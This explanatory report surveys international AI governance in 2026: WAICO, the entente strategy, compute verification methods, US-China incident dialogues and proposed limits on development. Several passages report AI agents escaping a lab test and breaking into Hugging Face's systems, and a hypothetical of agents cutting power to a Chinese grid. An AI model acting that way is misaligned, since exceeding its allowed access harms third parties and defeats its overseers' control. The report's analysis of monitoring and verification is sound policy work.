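China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that the organisation was not yet fully operational.

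The agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty, so it has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica, but it doesn't set rules for developers. WAICO is meant to focus on practical partnerships and on building skills in poorer countries. When China proposed the organization, a Chinese official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

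WAICO withholds nothing from outsiders, so it is not strictly an alliance. It could become one in practice if China gave members cheaper chips or earlier access to models. Its main attraction is that it offers help to countries that the American groupings treat mainly as suppliers or smuggling risks. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members, are also on the BIS list.

### The entente argument

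The best-known case for an alliance of democracies comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which adopts what it calls an "entente strategy". The argument has five steps:

1. Powerful AI will give a great military and economic advantage to whoever has it first.
2. Democracies can gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing the chip supply chain and building quickly.
3. They can block or delay their rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them.
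4. They can use the lead to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support them.
5. As more countries accept, the remaining rivals will do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

The plan has a solid basis because democracies control most of the supply chain. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the plan, since Anthropic would face less competition if Chinese developers had fewer chips.

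The lead may be too short for the later steps. Turning a better model into better weapons and then negotiating with dozens of governments would take years, and a rival a few months behind could wait until it caught up. Recursive self-improvement might lengthen the lead, but Rhodium describes this as the open question on which the whole debate depends. Since 2026 Amodei has also wanted to slow frontier AI development, which would use up part of the lead. As Rhodium describes this position, the United States can safely slow down only if controls slow China at the same time.

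Export controls may also strengthen China's chip industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Huawei has benefited most from the controls because they removed its foreign competition and convinced Chinese firms that they needed domestic suppliers. Federal Reserve research cited by Lawfare found that the controls cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, which could reduce their research spending. But China made self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing a goal in 2015, seven years before the chip controls, so the controls probably sped up a policy that Beijing would have followed anyway.

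China can also retaliate, and it has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers need. A government that sees its rivals seeking military superiority also has more reason to race to develop AI.

Beijing seems even less likely to accept the final offer, because giving up the competition would leave it dependent on the goodwill of a coalition that had just used AI to gain military superiority over it. Even America's allies have reason to doubt that goodwill after the June 2026 blocks on two Claude models.

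Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The programme helped create the international inspection system, but it also spread the means to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. A coalition could cut off a country that misused AI provided as an online service, but it couldn't take back model weights it had shared.

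The plan also assumes that the democracies can build powerful AI safely and agree on what that requires. The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in 2024 that nobody knew how to control such systems, so a race to build them would have no winner. The allies are far from a common standard. The EU can order a dangerous model off its market, while the June statement under Pax Silica favours light regulation. The allies don't all agree on denial either, and the American government is itself divided. CEPA's *US Chips and China* observes that the White House has assumed it can shape China's rise but not stop it, while Congress still considers denial feasible.

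Of the five steps, denial has the most evidence behind it, and that evidence supports a delay of uncertain length. There is almost no evidence that rivals will eventually accept the bargain.

### What middle powers can do together

Middle powers are states that don't build frontier AI on the scale of the United States or China but have something those countries need. In theory, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could use their hold on chipmaking to stop the growth of computing power in the United States and China, or demand safety conditions in return for supplying them.

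They are unlikely to try, because all three rely on the United States for defence and their companies' best customers are American. Washington also has legal leverage, since the light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from San Diego. According to Elcano, Europe's lack of a coherent chip policy weakens its position further.

Middle powers would probably find it easier to combine their market power than to build a frontier model together. If Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada adopted the EU's testing and incident-reporting requirements, a lab would lose much more revenue by withholding a model from all of them than from Europe alone. These countries could also share the cost of testing. A dozen rich countries could afford the roughly $3 billion in chips needed to build a frontier model, but they would still need American designs and would compete with the labs for the same few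 thousand specialists.

### Whether blocs help or hinder a global agreement

During the Cold War, the United States controlled exports both with and without Soviet cooperation. CoCom, which restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, never admitted the Soviet Union. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia in 1996, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and its members gave up the veto they had held over one another's sales. Seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test. Moscow and Washington were still rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. China joined the group in 2004.

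Pax Silica looks more like CoCom, because its purpose is to keep an advantage over China and it has published no terms on which China could join. A group formed around a danger that Beijing also fears, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, would have a better chance of growing into a global agreement.

Chip controls don't rule out such an agreement. The two governments held talks on AI in September 2026, and BIS issued its November rule days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The controls also give Washington something to offer in negotiations, but they lose that value as China learns to make its own chips. Chips from Chinese factories would also be harder for foreign inspectors to count.

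## Verifying that a rival keeps an agreement

The United States and China won't take each other's word that they are complying, so a serious limit on frontier AI would need verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They conclude that states can't yet verify limits on data-centre computing but could after a few years of serious work.

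### Catching a breach in time

Verification lets others check a party's claims and look for activities it didn't declare. It differs from transparency, which is whatever a party chooses to show. When a lab publishes a safety report, for example, readers can't see what it left out.

Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance but refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND.

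Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. A government needs to learn of a serious violation early enough to respond. The IAEA's inspection agreements apply this standard to nuclear material by aiming for "timely detection" of the diversion of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. A yearly visit would be little use if a state could turn diverted plutonium into a bomb within weeks.

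For AI, the time available to detect a violation and respond is roughly the length of the forbidden training run. Suppose a run takes 100 days. A rival that discovers it on day 30 has 70 days to protest, threaten sanctions or restart its own training. By day 130 the model is finished, and the violator may already be using it to build the next one. The prospect of early detection also deters cheating, because a government that expects to lose its head start has less reason to violate the agreement.

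### Why inspectors would count chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to police. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and a researcher can memorize the idea behind it and take it to another country. Electricity is easier to measure, but almost everything uses it.

AI chips are physical, expensive and specialised, and they depend on very few suppliers. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. By contrast, nobody has found a good way to verify a ban on cyber weapons, because a cyber weapon might need only a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary computers.

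A training run of 10^26 operations illustrates what inspectors would be looking for. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second typically achieves about 40% of that in training, or 4 × 10^14. The run therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.3 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts, as much as roughly 30,000 American homes.

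Better algorithms shrink this footprint. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a developer can train an equally capable model with 10^25 operations, and after a hundredfold gain, with 10^24. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how data centres of different sizes are cooled.

| Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
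| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the chips fit in about three shipping containers |

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that pace, a tenfold reduction takes a little over two years. A treaty with a fixed limit on the number of operations would by then permit much more capable models than intended. Lowering the limit to keep up would mean that inspectors had to look for much smaller sites.

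The newest models are easier to monitor because developers keep using more compute to build them. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent any particular capability from spreading. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced models, so that governments have time to understand each new capability and prepare defences before it spreads.

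### Finding the chips

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors could easily register new chips by following them from a handful of factories to the data centres that install them, but older chips are already scattered around the world. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous training runs of the size above.

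Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities, although it was looking only for large facilities. Servers in known places could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The method works only if nobody can extract the secret key with which the chip signs its replies. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that protecting the key probably requires better chip security. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

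A chip registry reveals little about how a company builds its models. Armed forces would object more than companies, because a list of their chips could serve as a list of targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite a similar risk.

Satellites can look for undeclared sites without permission from the country they pass over, and they work well for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed four smaller ones, all below 4 megawatts. The 40-megawatt site in the calculation above would probably stand out, but its 4-megawatt successor might not. This evidence comes from one small open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. The evidence also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap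 and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can confirm a suspicion that a building is a data centre. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. Getting the records usually requires the local utility's help, which a hostile government can refuse. Satellite images and power data reveal few of the monitored country's secrets, but they can't show what the chips inside a building are computing.

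### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, compare the building with its plans, check how the machines connect and install cameras so that nothing leaves unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start these inspections immediately. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted more intrusive visits under the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues expect visits to data centres to expose less than visits to missile sites did, because a person can't read a model's weights by looking at a rack of computers. They see the number of chips as the main difficulty, since inspectors couldn't keep re-examining millions of them. Inspectors could instead check a site thoroughly once, then return for repairs and random visits.

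Inspectors also learn little from a visit about how the owner uses the chips, because the same machines can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Several proposals therefore rely on compute accounting, in which the owner declares what its chips did and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

A site with 100,000 chips can supply 10 million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors match 95% of that to permitted work, 500,000 chip-days are unaccounted for. A training run of 10^26 operations needs 2.9 million chip-days, so the owner can't have done one there in that time. But if training becomes ten times more efficient, an equally capable model needs only 290,000 chip-days, which would fit within the unaccounted 5%.

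The declarations contain a lab's most valuable secrets, including its code, its training data and the weights themselves. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check them without handing them to a rival:

1. Equipment in the data centre computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the data passing through it. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but any later change to the data would no longer match it.
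2. The owner gives the hashes to the inspecting government and keeps the data.
3. The owner later sends the data to a neutral data centre, which both governments have helped to build and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, test whether the work followed the rules and report only the result.

Nobody has built such a neutral data centre, but researchers are working on some of its parts. For the first step, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The design focuses on the traffic of models serving customers. The device wouldn't directly stop a secret training run inside the data centre, but it would make the finished model harder to get out.

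#### Mechanisms in the chip

Some leading AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for confidential safety tests. In principle, such chips could also sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model.

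Baker and colleagues consider this the most informative approach and perhaps the least secure. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related security technologies from Intel and AMD in 2024. If the flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed by an American company, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. Some versions would also enforce the agreement by making chips refuse unapproved work, but whoever controls the approvals could then switch off a rival's AI.

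#### Sensors beside the chip

Governments could add separate sensors to chips already in use, and both sides could take the sensors apart to look for hidden functions. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and had a program flag any current that looked different. In a day of recordings, the program caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

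That easily meets the standard of early detection, but the result comes from a laboratory test of one chip running a model far smaller than frontier models. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a site with 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. They would also need a trustworthy recording of the permitted work to compare against. Measuring electrical current reveals much less than inspecting code or weights would.

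Estimates vary on how soon these methods could be ready. Harack and colleagues think developers might build and install devices beside the chips after as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to spread. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart agree that most technical methods need years of development, but argue that access can often take their place. For example, a government that lets inspectors stay in the building can rely on simpler hardware.

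### Inspectors who stay and insiders who talk

The INF Treaty set a precedent for continuous on-site inspection by letting each side keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving inspectors continuous physical access to large groups of AI chips until reliable hardware checks exist.

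Letting inspectors see a lab's chips is less sensitive than letting them read its code or training plans. A human inspector can notice things in that material that an automated test would miss, but nobody can erase what the inspector remembers afterwards. Microsoft and Huawei already show governments their source code in tightly controlled rooms, so companies will accept some of this risk to win customers. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic went further, but METR was an American evaluator at an American company. A lab would be much more reluctant to admit someone who reports to a rival government.

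Whistleblowers can reveal violations of almost any kind, including secret sites and false declarations. A treaty could protect them, offer them rewards and guarantee regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. It could also limit inspectors' questions to a narrow list so that honest employees don't give away trade secrets. Governments could set this up quickly, since it needs no new technology.

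A large project is hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. AI agents are also reducing the number of people a project needs, so inspectors may lose some of their best potential sources.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a rival without its consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But governments can't always use this intelligence, because publishing the evidence may expose its source, and allies may not believe an accusation without seeing the evidence.

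Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each had an even chance of catching a violation, a violator would escape all three only one time in eight. But three ways of monitoring declared data centres add little protection against an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will look for the weakest part of the system, so the whole system is roughly as strong as that part. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as algorithms improve, the search for hidden sites will fail before the monitoring of known ones.

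### The nuclear and biological weapons treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited the declared facilities while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, including in other buildings on the same site. The programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activities, and many countries have agreed to these powers.

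In North Korea, verification worked but enforcement failed. In 1992, IAEA measurements showed that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. Years of negotiation followed, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The nuclear comparison is too optimistic for AI. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself, but the same AI chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. A state that steals model weights can also copy them without limit, which it can't do with plutonium. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require inspections in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. An AI agreement would have to begin with those two countries, so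 the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, is a closer model for inspections between them.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped draft the treaty and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but couldn't prove it.

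Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet no senior scientist defected and described it until 1989. That is strong evidence against relying on whistleblowers alone, at least in a police state. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

An agreement on biological weapons is harder to verify than one on frontier AI would be today. A weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and inspectors who tried to tell them apart might learn a drug company's trade secrets. Frontier training still requires tens of thousands of specialised chips. Each gain in efficiency makes AI more like the biological case, though, because it lets a violator train in a smaller, more ordinary-looking building.

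Governments also had less to lose from a breach of the biological treaty. According to Harack and colleagues, the great powers accepted it without inspections partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. They had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would have no such protection, and is unlikely to accept a promise it can't check.

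## What the United States and China have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed only on things that need no inspections. They have promised to talk about AI's risks, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. A director-general at China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, and State Department and White House officials led the American side. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described the result as very limited consensus and no agreement. That August, a Chinese press release pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the second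 round never took place and that the channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow commitment leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning, where a false alarm could give a leader only a few minutes to make that decision. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published the view that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two sides should look for red lines both can accept.

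### The September 2026 summit

Talks on AI resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first exchange took place in September, during trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchange candid, in-depth and constructive. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, used those meetings to press for a channel for AI incidents.

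Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, and each government then published its own account of what they had settled. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
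| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two governments give nearly the same dates but use different names. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese government kept calling it AI. The scope is probably the same under either name, but if the American term were taken literally, the channel would have no incidents to cover, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

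Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Judged by the measure used earlier for treaties and codes, the September understanding imposes no legal obligation, has little precision and delegates nothing to a third party, but it includes both of the states that matter most.

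### What happened in November

The governments left the details for the next round. Chinese negotiators said that time had been very short in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary. It listed three topics for November:

1. a shared way to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
2. rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if a side doesn't report;
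3. a wider framework in which China takes full part and more countries have a voice.

Bessent's expectations only partly matched this. In a November 10 speech, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, but gave no rules for using it.

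It is unclear whether a separate November exchange took place. As of November 17, the governments had not announced when it would take place, who would staff the channel or what would trigger an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month.

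Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go far beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations. That narrower version might not cover a drone that picks its own target, which is a military decision but which few people would call a major operation.

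In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but the account doesn't mention military decisions or any agreement about them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing confirms the military agreement, it is best treated as one side's description of a conversation. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

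### What the Cold War hotline and naval rules did

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter link. The two governments set it up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think.

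The hotline was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet ships were nearby, and Moscow might have thought the aircraft were joining the war, so President Johnson used the hotline to explain where they were going and why.

But leaders can also lie over a hotline. When President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, even though one of the first things they did was kill the Afghan leader. The hotline also did not restrain the arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

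The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 did more, because it changed how the American and Soviet navies behaved. Their crews had been harassing each other for years, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Under the agreement, ships could no longer simulate attacks by aiming their weapons at each other. Each navy gave several days' notice of dangerous exercises, and officers met every year to go over complaints. Serious incidents became less common, even though the agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet. Deliberate confrontation didn't end, however, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed.

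Judging by what the governments have published, the AI channel is more like the hotline than the naval agreement. Yuyuan Tantian's second topic would bring it closer to the naval agreement by adding fixed rules and consequences. An AI version of that agreement might require labs to mark their test agents' traffic so that a foreign victim could identify the agents, or it might ban autonomous agents from the other country's power grid. Such rules would be harder to apply than the naval ones because an admiral can give orders to a ship's captain, while most frontier agents belong to private companies.

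China and the United States have had a maritime agreement since 1998. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, takes it as a model for AI talks and argues that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But Beijing called off the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

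### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose software agents break into the control system of a power grid in eastern China and cut off electricity to two million people. Investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia. The agents could have escaped from a test at an American lab, much like those that attacked Hugging Face. They could belong to the US military. Or a criminal group could have rented the servers to run an open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one.

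A Tsinghua CISS text warns that the two governments distrust each other so much that they could easily misread such an incident as deliberate escalation. A message from Washington could help, but how much depends on its content. In an invented example, Beijing at first sees a 40% chance that the incident was an American attack and a 60% chance that it was an American accident. It expects Washington to report a real accident 90% of the time and to falsely claim an accident after half of all attacks.

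If Washington reports an accident, the chance that the incident was an attack falls to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.54), or 27%. That may still be too high to calm a government whose hospitals have lost power. The message could also include the addresses and stolen passwords the agents are using, so that Chinese engineers can shut them out. An honest government would gladly send these, while an attacker might do so only one time in twenty, so including them would lower the chance of an attack to below 4%.

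If no message comes, the chance of an attack rises to 77%, because Beijing expected to hear about an accident. A channel can therefore make things worse if the innocent government doesn't know what has happened. Washington could easily be in that position, because no federal law on frontier AI obliges the lab to tell it, and California's law usually allows 15 days to tell the state. At Hugging Face, the company cut off the agents' access two days after they first ran code on its machines.

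If criminals are responsible, neither government knows this at first. They could compare evidence over the channel, but each would risk revealing how closely it watches the other's networks.

The September understanding requires nothing more once the power is back, so the lab can restart the same test the next morning and train a more capable model the following month.

### What each government wants and fears

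In September Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other (Li and Yan, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, 2026). He wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Chinese officials complain mainly about being excluded. A reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about the declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine partners. She called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (Yicai, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026).

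China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China, in the editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). Some Chinese commentators see the safety argument as a form of containment. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's essay on slowing down as a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reported.

The American government wants to be warned of accidents but does not want any limit on its own companies. After agreeing to the channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Washington also fears the theft of frontier AI, and a White House memo accused Chinese entities of it before the May summit, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with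 Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* cites the Geneva meeting as evidence that Beijing treats the dialogue as one support for the whole relationship, as it once treated climate talks, while Washington treats it as a specialised matter of national security. If so, disputes unrelated to AI could disrupt the AI talks, as happened with the climate talks, which Beijing suspended after Pelosi's visit.

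The interests of the United States and China are closest on preventing third parties from misusing AI. Another Tsinghua CISS text calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse.

### How much analysts expect

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to lead to agreements that constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, doesn't expect arms control but thinks the governments could agree on red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which describes both positions, argues that even an agreement on red lines is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

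Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She said it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which they have now done.

People who expect nothing from the channel can cite China's handling of earlier ones. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing may see silence as a way to show anger or avoid admitting fault. This is a serious objection to relying on a hotline in a crisis, but a weaker one to exchanging technical warnings, which help the country that receives them.

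Pre-release testing looks like the most promising next step. Bessent put it on his agenda, and Gilad Abiri argues in the Caixin article that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The governments could compare test methods without revealing model weights or agreeing to any limit. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could act first while the federal government was slow. California has already signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese ministries.

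### What scientists have agreed unofficially

Scientists have been more specific than their governments. Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western researchers have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants include two Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao.

In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or seek undue power. It should not substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It should also not be able to mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

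These red lines could supply much of the shared definition of serious risk that Yuyuan Tantian put first on the November agenda. Some cases would still be hard to classify. For example, the agents at Hugging Face broke into a company on their own, but it is debatable whether they did enough damage to cross the line on cyberattacks. At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists called for states to register advanced models and for researchers to develop ways of verifying safety claims, but neither these proposals nor the red lines bind any government or lab.

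It is hard to tell how much such meetings influence official policy. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua began discussing military AI in 2019, five years before the Lima statement, and some of the same people advise their governments. But the United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, so in Lima it only had to persuade China to join.

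## Proposed agreements to limit, slow or halt AI development

The United States and China have made no agreement that limits what a lab may build. Several proposals would set such limits, ranging from shared principles to a worldwide ban on large training runs. Britain is promoting the mildest proposal. The strictest come from two small research groups in California, and no government has adopted them.

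### The Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives it four principles:

1. AI should do what people intend, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
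2. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham was acting on a briefing from the AI Security Institute that warned of the growing risks. After talking to the institute and the heads of labs, he said that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. He told MPs that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute tests frontier models itself, so its warning doesn't rest only on what the companies tell it.

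G20 agreements are political promises, so the Compact would not be legally binding. As described so far, it has no threshold that triggers a duty, no inspectors and no penalty. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, which could make the principles more precise. Leaders won't meet in Manchester until November 27 and 28, 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

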